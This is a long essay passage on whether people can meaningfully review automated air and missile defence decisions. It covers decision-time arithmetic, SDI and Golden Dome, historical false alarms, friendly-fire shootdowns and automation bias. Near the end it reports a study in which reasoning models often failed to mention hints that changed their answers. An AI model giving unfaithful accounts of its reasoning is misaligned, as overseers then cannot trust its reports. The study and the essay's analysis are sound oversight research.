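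Suppose the defenders want to destroy the bomber at least 50 miles from the city. It reaches that point after fifteen minutes. A fighter on alert needed up to five minutes to take off and would need another five to fly the 50 miles at the bomber's speed. That leaves five minutes for the decision. The B model of the BOMARC missile needed only thirty seconds to launch. If it then covered the 50 miles in two minutes, the crew would have twelve and a half minutes to decide, so a faster weapon can give people more time to think.

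The second formula shares the window out among the decisions:

*review time = reviewers × window ÷ decisions*

If thirty bombers arrive together and three weapons directors divide them up, like the three defending teams at Duluth, each director handles ten on average. A director with five minutes to review ten bombers has thirty seconds for each.

A machine is too fast for human review when it leaves less time than a competent person needs to check the case, and that time depends on the check. A director with thirty seconds could easily read the label on a track, which takes a second or two, but could not find out whether the label was right if that meant sending a pilot to look, which takes many minutes.

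The second formula is also generous, because it assumes that the reviewers start at once, share the work evenly and never wait for each other. If two people have to examine every case, the time available for each review halves. Reviewers have more time, however, if attackers arrive one after another rather than together.

### Missiles and drones

The same calculation gives very different results for other attackers. The speeds, distances and delays below for the sea-skimming missile and the drones are illustrative round numbers.

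A sea-skimming missile flies just above the waves so that the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar. A radar can detect an object up to roughly 1.4 × (√radar height + √object height) miles away, with heights in feet. A radar 64 feet above the water would detect a missile flying at 16 feet when it is about 17 miles away. Suppose the missile flies at 600 miles an hour, the crew has to destroy it at least two miles out, and the system delay is thirty seconds. The missile covers the fifteen miles in ninety seconds, which leaves a window of one minute. One officer facing four missiles has fifteen seconds for each. This missile is no faster than the bomber, but the crew detects it much later.

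At 1,800 miles an hour, the missile would cover the same fifteen miles in thirty seconds. The system delay would use up all thirty seconds, so people would have to make any decision before the missile appeared.

Small drones are slow, but they can come in large numbers. Suppose forty of them approach at 60 miles an hour, a radar detects them at three miles, and the defenders must stop them half a mile away. Another thirty-second delay leaves two minutes for review, twice as long as for the slower sea-skimming missile, but a single operator has only three seconds per drone.

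A ballistic missile's speed changes throughout its flight, so times are simpler to work with than distances. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), a set of seminar slides, divides the flight into three phases. The engines burn for about three minutes in the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and takes about thirty seconds to come down through the atmosphere. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, also chaired the group that wrote *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025) for the American Physical Society.

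An earlier study for the society, which Lamb co-chaired in 2003, dealt with the boost phase. According to the published abstract of *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, detection, decision, launch and interception must all happen within one short period. Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost-phase missile defense* reports that an interceptor fired at a liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile would have less than 170 seconds to reach it.

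If such a missile burns for four minutes and the interceptor needs all 170 seconds, seventy seconds remain. If the satellites and computers take a minute of that to detect the launch and establish a track, the defenders have ten seconds to decide. Energy Daily reported that the study likewise concluded that defenders would have only seconds, even in the most optimistic scenarios. They might have to decide before they knew whether the rocket was a missile or a space mission.

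| Attack | Window | Reviewers and decisions | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers at 600 mph, detected at 200 miles | 5 minutes | 3 directors, 30 bombers | 30 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missiles at 600 mph, detected at 17 miles | 1 minute | 1 officer, 4 missiles | 15 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missiles at 1,800 mph, detected at 17 miles | None | Any number | None |
| Small drones at 60 mph, detected at 3 miles | 2 minutes | 1 operator, 40 drones | 3 seconds |
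| Ballistic missile in its boost phase | 10 seconds | 1 officer, 1 missile | 10 seconds |

The defenders have much more time while the warhead is coasting, but the target is harder. As the Arms Control Association explains, a missile in its boost phase is large, hot and in one piece. Afterwards it may release several smaller, colder and faster objects, some of which may be decoys. Twenty extra minutes help a reviewer only if the sensors can distinguish warheads from decoys.

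### Speed and workload

Reviewers have less time for each decision when the enemy moves faster or when they have more decisions to make. A defender can gain time against a bomber by detecting it earlier, as the United States did by building radar stations across the Arctic, or by using a faster weapon, but either takes years to prepare.

Workload is easier to change. An enemy can increase it by sending more bombers, but the defender decides how many trained people are on duty and how many cases each one handles. An army working through a list of targets chosen with AI has even more control, because it can often decide how many to attack in a day.

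Hiring more people relieves only the second pressure. Twenty operators would have a minute for each of the forty drones instead of three seconds. The faster sea-skimming missile leaves no time for a decision, however many officers are on duty. Some decisions also cannot be divided among several people, such as the NORAD commander's decision to raise the alert.

Computers can speed up decisions and still give people more to review. In a 2025 Air Force experiment called DASH 2, software helped crews decide how to respond in simulated battles. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced thirty times as many options as teams of people working alone. If an officer had five minutes to compare plans, going from three plans to ninety would cut the time for each from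 100 seconds to just over three. Software could rank the plans and show only the best few, but then the officer would depend on the ranking.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI argues that with less than a few seconds, the operator may approve the weapon's decisions without really reviewing them. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that have to react quickly.

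Five seconds is a sensible minimum for noticing what a screen shows, but it is hardly enough time to check whether the information is correct. The exemption is also understandable, since a ship's crew should not have to let a missile hit them to comply with the rule. But it removes the protection when the enemy's speed leaves the least time for review. The rule would do more good when the military controls how quickly it acts.

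Having plenty of time does not guarantee a decision, because people may still lack the authority to act. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that the base detected the drones but could not determine their purpose, and that nobody had the authority to act.

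### From Safeguard to the Strategic Defense Initiative

SAGE's crews had minutes to deal with a bomber, but later defences had to deal with missiles. Safeguard, the first American defence against long-range missiles to enter service, opened in North Dakota in 1975, and the Army shut down its interceptors early the next year. It used two types of nuclear-armed interceptor: Spartan, meant to destroy warheads in space, and Sprint, meant to destroy any that reached the atmosphere.

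By Lamb's figures, a warhead spends about thirty seconds in the atmosphere. If ten warheads came down together, an officer would have had at most three seconds for each, even with no system delay. Nobody could have reviewed Sprint's targets one at a time, so any useful human decision would have had to come earlier and cover the whole attack.

In 1983 President Reagan announced a much more ambitious programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its planners wanted weapons in space that could destroy Soviet missiles during the boost phase, before they released their warheads. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, defended the programme in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), which says the boost phase lasts four or five minutes and the rest of the attack less than forty.

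The Soviet Union could also shorten the boost phase by introducing faster-burning missiles. *SDI* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said the United States would then probably need directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, to catch the missiles in time. A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, which reduces the system delay, but the time left for a decision still depended partly on how fast Soviet missiles burned.

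Critics concluded that a computer would have to decide when to open fire. The Heritage Foundation replied that the Pentagon was designing SDI to a "man-in-the-loop requirement". A commander would have to authorize the system to open fire, and the computers would then choose the targets and time the shots. The commander could also override the computers to shut the system down. One proposed design, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with enough computing power to work almost entirely by itself.

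The commander was in the loop for the battle as a whole but not for each shot. Once the battle began, he was on the loop, meaning that he could stop the system but had little time to decide whether to do so. An officer with ten seconds to veto an attack on a rocket needs as much information and thought as one with ten seconds to approve it.

This arrangement also depended heavily on the software, because nobody would check its choices during the battle. The Office of Technology Assessment thought dependable software would be very hard to produce, since the Pentagon could not test it realistically. Charles Zraket, who had helped write the 1957 account of SAGE and by then headed MITRE, was on the study's advisory panel. The Heritage Foundation answered that the Pentagon could run detailed simulations and spread the software over many small computers, so that one failure would not bring down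 the rest. Both measures would help with faults that engineers could anticipate, but less with faults that no simulation had included.

The Heritage Foundation also played down the danger of firing by mistake, pointing out that space-based interceptors had no heat shields and would burn up if they fell towards the Earth. This was a good answer to the fear that SDI might start a war as an accidental nuclear launch could, but it did not address the chance that an interceptor might work properly and hit the wrong rocket, such as one carrying astronauts.

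### The law on human decisions

In December 1987 Congress passed a defence act whose Section 224 is headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making". The section, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2014), bars federal agencies from planning, funding or helping to develop command systems that would let certain missile defences "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire except by affirmative human decision". Someone "at an appropriate level of authority" must make that decision.

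The section covers only strategic defence against ballistic missiles in the boost phase and the post-boost phase, the short period when a missile releases its warheads. It does not cover warheads already coasting or falling, or defence against aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. It restricts what agencies may develop but gives no instructions to the officers who would use the system.

The wording is also ambiguous about what a person must decide. If "initiate" refers to each engagement, a person must approve every shot, which would be impossible in a large attack. If it refers to opening fire at all, one decision could start the whole defence. The second reading seems more natural because the section is about who may start firing. It also matches how the Heritage Foundation described SDI's design two years later.

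Section 224 doesn't say how close to an attack a person must make the decision. Eisenhower's advance authorization for air defence was a deliberate human decision, but commanders could have acted on it years later. If such a standing order satisfied the section, the law would require very little of anyone on the day of an attack.

Section 224 was very probably still in force at the end of 2024. It is a statutory note, a provision that has the force of law but that the Code's editors print beneath a related section. In the later edition of the Code, *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the editors replaced the full text with a summary in the past tense, which makes it look as if the provision no longer applies. But they did the same with other unrepealed provisions, and they normally record repeals. They recorded no repeal of Section 224, although they recorded one for Section 226 of the same act and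 several more from December 2024, when Congress rearranged much of missile defence law.

Congress has since updated national missile defence policy to match President Trump's Golden Dome programme through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*. A policy update does not by itself repeal a limit on development, but anyone relying on Section 224 today would have to check the acts passed since 2024.

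### Golden Dome

In January 2025, Trump ordered Golden Dome, a planned network of sensors, satellites and interceptors to protect the United States from missiles. It revives SDI's idea of attacking missiles from space during the boost phase. *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a physics conference talk, gives two reasons for this approach. Decoys and other countermeasures make warheads hard to stop once they are coasting, and interceptors stationed at a safe distance on land, at sea or in aircraft cannot reach an intercontinental missile during the boost phase.

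Officials in the Golden Dome programme have expected from an early stage to automate much of the work. Slides that Defense One (2025) obtained from a meeting with industry included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, went further the same month, arguing that the command system would have to make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

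Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a more limited case in 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. He described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. He thought AI might tell a missile from a decoy and choose which weapon to use, according to Pirate Wires' *Inside Pentagon Anthropic Deal Culture Clash*. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he also told Senator Joni Ernst that Golden Dome "has an autonomous element to it", referring to a space-based interceptor that could hit such a missile in the first 90 seconds after launch.

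Those 90 seconds have to cover detection, tracking, the decision and the interceptor's flight. If detection and tracking took 30 seconds, half the time assumed earlier, 60 would remain for the decision and the flight. The Cipher Brief's *The Golden Dome Missile Defense Plan and a New Arms Race* quotes Charles Galbreath, a retired Space Force colonel, as saying that directed energy "reduces travel time, which gives you a bit more margin", the same point SDI's planners made.

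Michael considered automatic fire a low risk here. In comments reported by SecurityWeek, he said that a human operator might not be able to tell what he was aiming at, but that in space "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". That is true if the target is a missile, but the 2003 physicists' study had found that the defenders might not know this when they had to fire. The study also warned that a warhead might survive a successful interception and land short of its target, possibly on a populated area that was not under attack.

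General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, said in January 2026 that his first priorities were a basic command-and-control system and connecting interceptors to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. By August, the military had held its first large tests. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said the tests were meant to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons.

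Guetlein gave the clearest official account of the human role on 14 September 2026. He said Golden Dome could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerated, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant, who quote him, work in the defence industry and support Golden Dome. They agree that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the time available, but they ask who decides that the threat has accelerated and which engagements the system would then carry out by itself.

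Guetlein's plan deals better with workload than with speed. As an attack grows, officers could hand the system more of the decisions they don't have time to make. But a missile launched in peacetime burns no longer than one launched during a war. A surprise attack would begin while people still had to approve every shot, and they might have only seconds to approve the first one. The Pentagon would therefore have to accept that it might miss the first missiles, or authorize some automatic fire in advance.

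Section 224, if it is still in force, seems to apply to Golden Dome's space-based interceptors. Only its heading mentions SDI. Guetlein's plan could comply if a suitably senior person decided to open fire and the computers then chose the individual targets. The system Porter described could not comply if its computers also decided when to open fire. A system with a fully automatic setting might break the rule even if nobody used that setting, because the law limits what a system would "permit". The answer would depend largely on whether turning the setting on counted as the affirmative decision.

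### What somebody can decide in seconds

A person with ten seconds can press a button to open fire, but probably cannot find out whether a distant rocket carries a warhead or a satellite. A more useful decision has to come earlier and concern something a person can judge in the time available.

One possibility is to switch the system on when an attack seems likely. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for close defence on ships, already works this way. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* explains that if too many missiles are coming in, an operator can turn on a program that selects and shoots at them automatically. In the second formula, this replaces many decisions with one. It can also lengthen the window, since a captain may have hours of warning of a possible attack before anybody fires a missile.

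However, the captain knows less than someone looking at a particular missile would. He can judge whether his ship is in danger and whether friendly aircraft are nearby, but he can't examine a target that hasn't appeared yet. His decision becomes less reliable the longer the gun stays on, because a friendly aircraft may arrive an hour later. For a space-based defence, the equivalent of that aircraft is a rocket carrying a satellite, and these now launch almost every day.

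Limits on the system can make it safer to authorise automatic fire. A commander might allow it to fire only at missiles rising from certain launch sites, only for the next hour, or only after a certain number have launched together. He could consider these limits carefully in advance, as the Joint Chiefs did when they restricted nuclear weapons in the defence of Florida. But an enemy who learned the limits could plan around them, for example by launching one missile fewer than the number that triggered automatic fire.

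Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend rules of this kind and point to Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection without human approval. The Israelis wrote the rules beforehand and have tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports rehearsing, but it is a weaker argument for automatic fire, because a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false interception might destroy another country's rocket. Golden Dome will also have no comparable record of real attacks to learn from.

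When a computer carries out rules, it is also harder to find out afterwards who decided what. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes software that already applies rules written months earlier to military space operations. The software acts in milliseconds, before any accountable person can reconstruct what it did. The important human decisions in Golden Dome may therefore be about these rules. Gopalaswamy and Dant reviewed the contracts awarded by October 2026 and found interceptors, satellites and launches, but no rule for connecting a sensor to a weapon and no test of such a rule.

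## Whether an operator can tell that the machine is wrong

Time to review a decision helps only if the reviewer has independent information to check it against. In 1962 the Air Force found that a saboteur could put a false hostile track into a SAGE computer. A senior director might have studied such a track for an hour without discovering that there was no aircraft, because every console in the building took its picture from the same computer. A telephone call to someone watching the radar itself might have quickly revealed the error.

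That call would have been an independent check, meaning information about the target that did not come through the system being supervised. A simple test is whether the information would still be right if the machine were wrong. Suppose a computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, and a second source makes the same mistake with one in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If the second source just repeats the computer's label, both will be wrong about one in 100, and the crew will be more confident in the label.

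### What SAGE crews could check

The best independent check in SAGE was a fighter pilot who flew up to an unidentified aircraft and looked at it. The crew could also question radar stations, air bases and neighbouring centers by telephone. Flight plans came from outside the radar network, but the computer made the first comparison with the tracks, and an error in that comparison could mislead the identification staff too. At the radar stations, height-finder operators and officers at the anti-jamming consoles saw the radar echoes directly.

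Operators in the direction center mostly worked from data that the computer had already sorted. They could not see echoes that somebody had painted out, and a "lost" track could keep moving across their screens without any new radar returns. They always saw the computer's conclusion, but they often had to ask for the evidence behind it.

Sending a pilot to look was also the slowest check, because a fighter first had to take off and reach the target. That delay was acceptable for one airliner with a missing flight plan. In a raid by hundreds of bombers, the crew would have had too few fighters and too little time to inspect every aircraft.

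### Warnings that people rejected

The officers who watched for ballistic missiles could not send a pilot to check what the radar had detected. In 1960 they depended on the first radar station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, which could give about 15 minutes' warning. According to the Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the rising moon set off the highest level of alarm at NORAD's headquarters on 5 October, days after the station entered service. The station scanned two fan-shaped areas of sky, one above the other. It detected something in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one.

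According to the history, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system did not go on to predict where any missiles would land. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, reports that the warning gave a certainty of 99.9 per cent. He adds that accounts differ on whether the staff calmly checked the system or came close to panic, and the Air Force had an obvious reason to prefer the calm version.

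The missing predictions were a test of consistency, since a real attack should have produced two signs and only one had appeared. They were not an independent check, because they would have come from the same radar and computers. NORAD could not check with a similar station either, because the second one, in Alaska, did not begin work until September 1961. The best independent evidence was the location of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was in New York visiting the United Nations, according to an article in the National Security Archive's collection.

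The equipment at Thule was working properly. The radar correctly detected the moon coming over the horizon, but its designers had not considered that the moon could set off an alarm. Engineers soon blocked the moon's echoes from the computer, but vehicles near the antennas and then orbiting satellites caused more false alarms, and each needed its own fix.

By 1979 NORAD also had satellites that detected the heat of a missile launch. On 9 November its screens, and those of Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. A military assistant, William Odom, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and reported 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would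 have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

The attack was a simulation. According to the Archive, test software had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. The press reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the warning center exposed the error by contacting the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. By the time everyone knew the alarm was false, ten fighters had taken off, and so had, without the president on board, the airborne command post from which he would have directed a nuclear war.

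On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer began putting 2s in place of zeros in its routine messages, so that they falsely reported missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. According to The Black Vault's *False nuclear attack warning, June 3, 1980*, an introduction to declassified records, the count went from 2 to 0 to 200, which helped operators to recognise the alarm as false. The sensors showed nothing unusual. The error recurred three days later, and the Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip.

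A U.S. Senate report divides the warning system into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts. In 1979 and 1980 the fault was in the computers, so people at the command posts could check the sensor data directly. That would not have worked at Thule, where the misleading signal came in through the sensor.

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter to expect more false alarms but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the Archive summarises, was less confident. He argued that American officials might have launched bombers or done something worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if the two countries had been in a crisis. A missile test would have been especially dangerous because the sensors would have had real missiles to detect.

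Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at a satellite warning centre, faced a similar decision in September 1983. The system reported five American missiles, and he had to judge the warning before ground radars could confirm or refute it. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, because that would be suicide. He reported a false alarm and was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. His reasoning was independent of the satellites, but it relied on a judgement about American strategy rather than a separate observation, so he would have been wrong if somebody had launched five missiles by accident.

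Some arithmetic shows why such doubts were reasonable, and how much a separate sensor adds. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year, and a real surprise attack comes once in a century. Only one of that century's 101 alarms is real, so an officer who knows only that the alarm has sounded should put the chance of an attack at about 1 per cent. Now suppose a separate sensor always confirms a real attack but confirms a false alarm only once in 1,000 times. A century would then bring, on average, one confirmed real attack and 0.1 confirmed false alarms, so the chance of an attack after a confirmation is about 91 per cent.

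### Errors that people accepted

In battle, by contrast, crews have good reason to think they are under attack. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a computerised system that links a ship's radar, tracking and weapons. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, and the attack killed all 290 people on board.

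The crew thought they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending towards them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the mistake about its height to a change of track number. Aegis first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then automatically switched it to 4131, the number in use on another American ship, the Sides. The number 4474 passed to an American A-6 landing on an aircraft carrier, so anyone who looked it up after that would have found an aircraft losing height. The captain did not know the number had changed.

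The Vincennes's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, although American Homefront Project (2025) quotes an analyst who draws the lesson that "what you see on the screen can sometimes be deceptive". The officer responsible for air defence could have discovered that the aircraft was climbing by checking the reported descent, but didn't. For this reason, some analysts classify the Vincennes as a case of trusting a machine too little. Bode and Watts instead attribute the disaster mainly to the difficulty of working under stress with such a complex system, which no one had used in combat before.

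The crew of the Vincennes also warned the aircraft by radio and took its silence as a sign of hostility, though the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. The Sides, which had no Aegis, received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists identified its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired, a few seconds too late to serve as an independent check. The skirmish with the gunboats involved the Vincennes and a different ship, so the crew of the Sides may have had less reason to expect an attack.

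The Army's Patriot missile system gave its crews even less to do. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, which was designed to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is far more likely.

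The Army therefore instructed crews at first not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot was used against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for anyone to approve each shot. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was delighted with the system. It then cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the risks, and 12 years later an Army investigator told him that it had "predicted everything that happened".

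Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. The system classified one of them, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computers could stay in automatic mode but nothing would fire until someone had checked again.

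The second look failed because of a misunderstanding about how the machine would respond to an order. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing several units ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the units were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a Navy F-18 instead. The Army's investigators thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight and doubts that the crew ever knew they had fired at an aircraft.

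Hawley blames the training more than the crews. The Army had taught them to trust Patriot "without question" and judged them on how well they performed routine drills, which gave them little practice in working out when the system might be wrong. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. That prevented more mistakes but, as Hawley notes, it also effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before a unit received permission to fire.

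Aegis was involved in another mistake on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and mistook the returning jets for missiles.

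The ship had two systems that should have exposed the mistake. One was a data link through which ships and aircraft shared their positions. The other, identification friend or foe, exchanged coded signals with aircraft, much as SAGE's Mark X transponders did. Both had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the people on watch did not know the identification system was down. An undetected failure like this can be worse than having no check, because the crew can take a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is not friendly when the fault is in their own equipment.

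The last warning came from the victims over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", and did not pass through Aegis. According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge each other strongly enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. In a more recent case, reported by Toropin (2026) in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, an American aircraft shot down an F-16 in December 2026 during the war with Iran, but the military is still investigating.

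Sources that seem independent can also be wrong together. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave the order to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. No computer had chosen the target. If the snipers and gunners already knew about the intercepts, they were looking for an enemy, and their reports were less independent than they seemed.

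| Case | Where the error began | Information from elsewhere | Time to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar detected the moon | Khrushchev was in New York | About 15 minutes | Rejected |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test software on live screens | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Minutes | Rejected after fighters took off |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty computer messages | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Minutes | Rejected after bombers started engines |
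| Petrov, 1983 | Satellites detected sunlight | Five missiles made no strategic sense | Minutes | Rejected |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Confusion over a track number | Another ship doubted the threat | 4 minutes | Accepted |
| Patriot and F-18, 2003 | Radar interference | None reached the crew in time | Very little | Accepted |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Failed identification equipment | Radio call from the aircraft | Minutes before the first shot | Accepted |

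These cases are too few and too different to prove a rule. People had a strong reason to wait before acting on a nuclear warning, since acting on a false one could have started a war, while a ship's crew that waits may die. Still, several minutes were not enough for the crew of the Vincennes, and Petrov correctly judged a warning false without a second sensor. People did best when they expected the machine to be wrong and could check it by other means.

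### Automation bias

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security if that person tends to agree with the machine.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task that required them to watch several gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right and told them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although they knew that the gauges were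 accurate.

The students often did not use the independent check available to them. Their failure to respond when the aid was silent is probably the more worrying result for air defence, because a crew then has no alarm to question. But the students had nothing at stake, and a trained crew might check more carefully.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a more military task with a much larger sample. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the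 results are useful background but do not show what a Patriot crew would do.

Doctors who have learned to use AI can still follow its bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The doctors had several minutes to think about each case and did not face the danger of an attack.

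However, relying on a machine is often sensible. Kahn points out that Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls of an F/A-18 while a catapult launches it from a carrier, because the flight computer flies the launch better and a pilot's correction could cause a crash. Catapult launches are much the same every time, and the Navy has tested the computer under those conditions, whereas an operator facing an unidentified aircraft in a battle cannot assume that the machine has been tested in similar conditions.

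Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the people who supervise machines are badly placed to catch their mistakes. Engineers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with the rarest and hardest cases, which the operator has had little practice for because the machine does the ordinary work. A more basic problem, she wrote, is that the human monitor has been given "an impossible task". If a computer makes the decisions because it can consider more information faster than a person can, then a person cannot check them by working through the same information.

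SAGE partly offset the loss of practice by requiring controllers like Odle to complete some interceptions every month by voice alone. Patriot crews' watches were mostly uneventful. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence center, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay fully alert for that long. Simulators help, but they can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which a person's judgement would matter most.

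### Written programs and learned models

People wrote the instructions in SAGE's program. Few operators can have understood all of them, but a programmer could explain why the program had dropped a track or labelled an aircraft friendly. ARI notes that Aegis and Patriot also follow written rules, so engineers can trace a mistake afterwards. Modern AI models instead learn their behaviour from large numbers of examples, and even their designers may be unable to say what rules the models use.

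Patriot shot down the F-18 even though its rules were written down. Engineers could explain exactly why it fired when its launchers became ready, but the officer who gave the order either did not know the rule or had forgotten it. Instructors can at least teach a written rule to the next crew, but they may not be able to list the conditions under which a learned model fails, because nobody knows them all.

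ARI gives the example of a model trained on aerial images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. It might still produce confident answers there, with nothing to warn the operator. The designers of the system at Thule similarly failed to foresee that it would pick up echoes from the moon, but engineers could identify those echoes and block them. Correcting a learned model usually means retraining it and testing it for new faults.

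Some models can explain their answers, but the explanations may be wrong. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked for cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both were general-purpose language models from early 2025, not targeting software, and newer models may do better. Even an accurate explanation comes from the system being supervised, so it can help an operator notice a bad argument but can't confirm that a reported aircraft is there.

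AI can also help people find mistakes. Ramos opposes letting machines decide whom to kill, but he thinks a system that compared reports from several sensors and pointed out contradictions might have stopped him from firing in 2009. Such a system would work best as a check on people, or on a different machine, if it used separate sensors. Two models trained on the same images may well make the same mistakes.

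### Better displays, stated uncertainty and training

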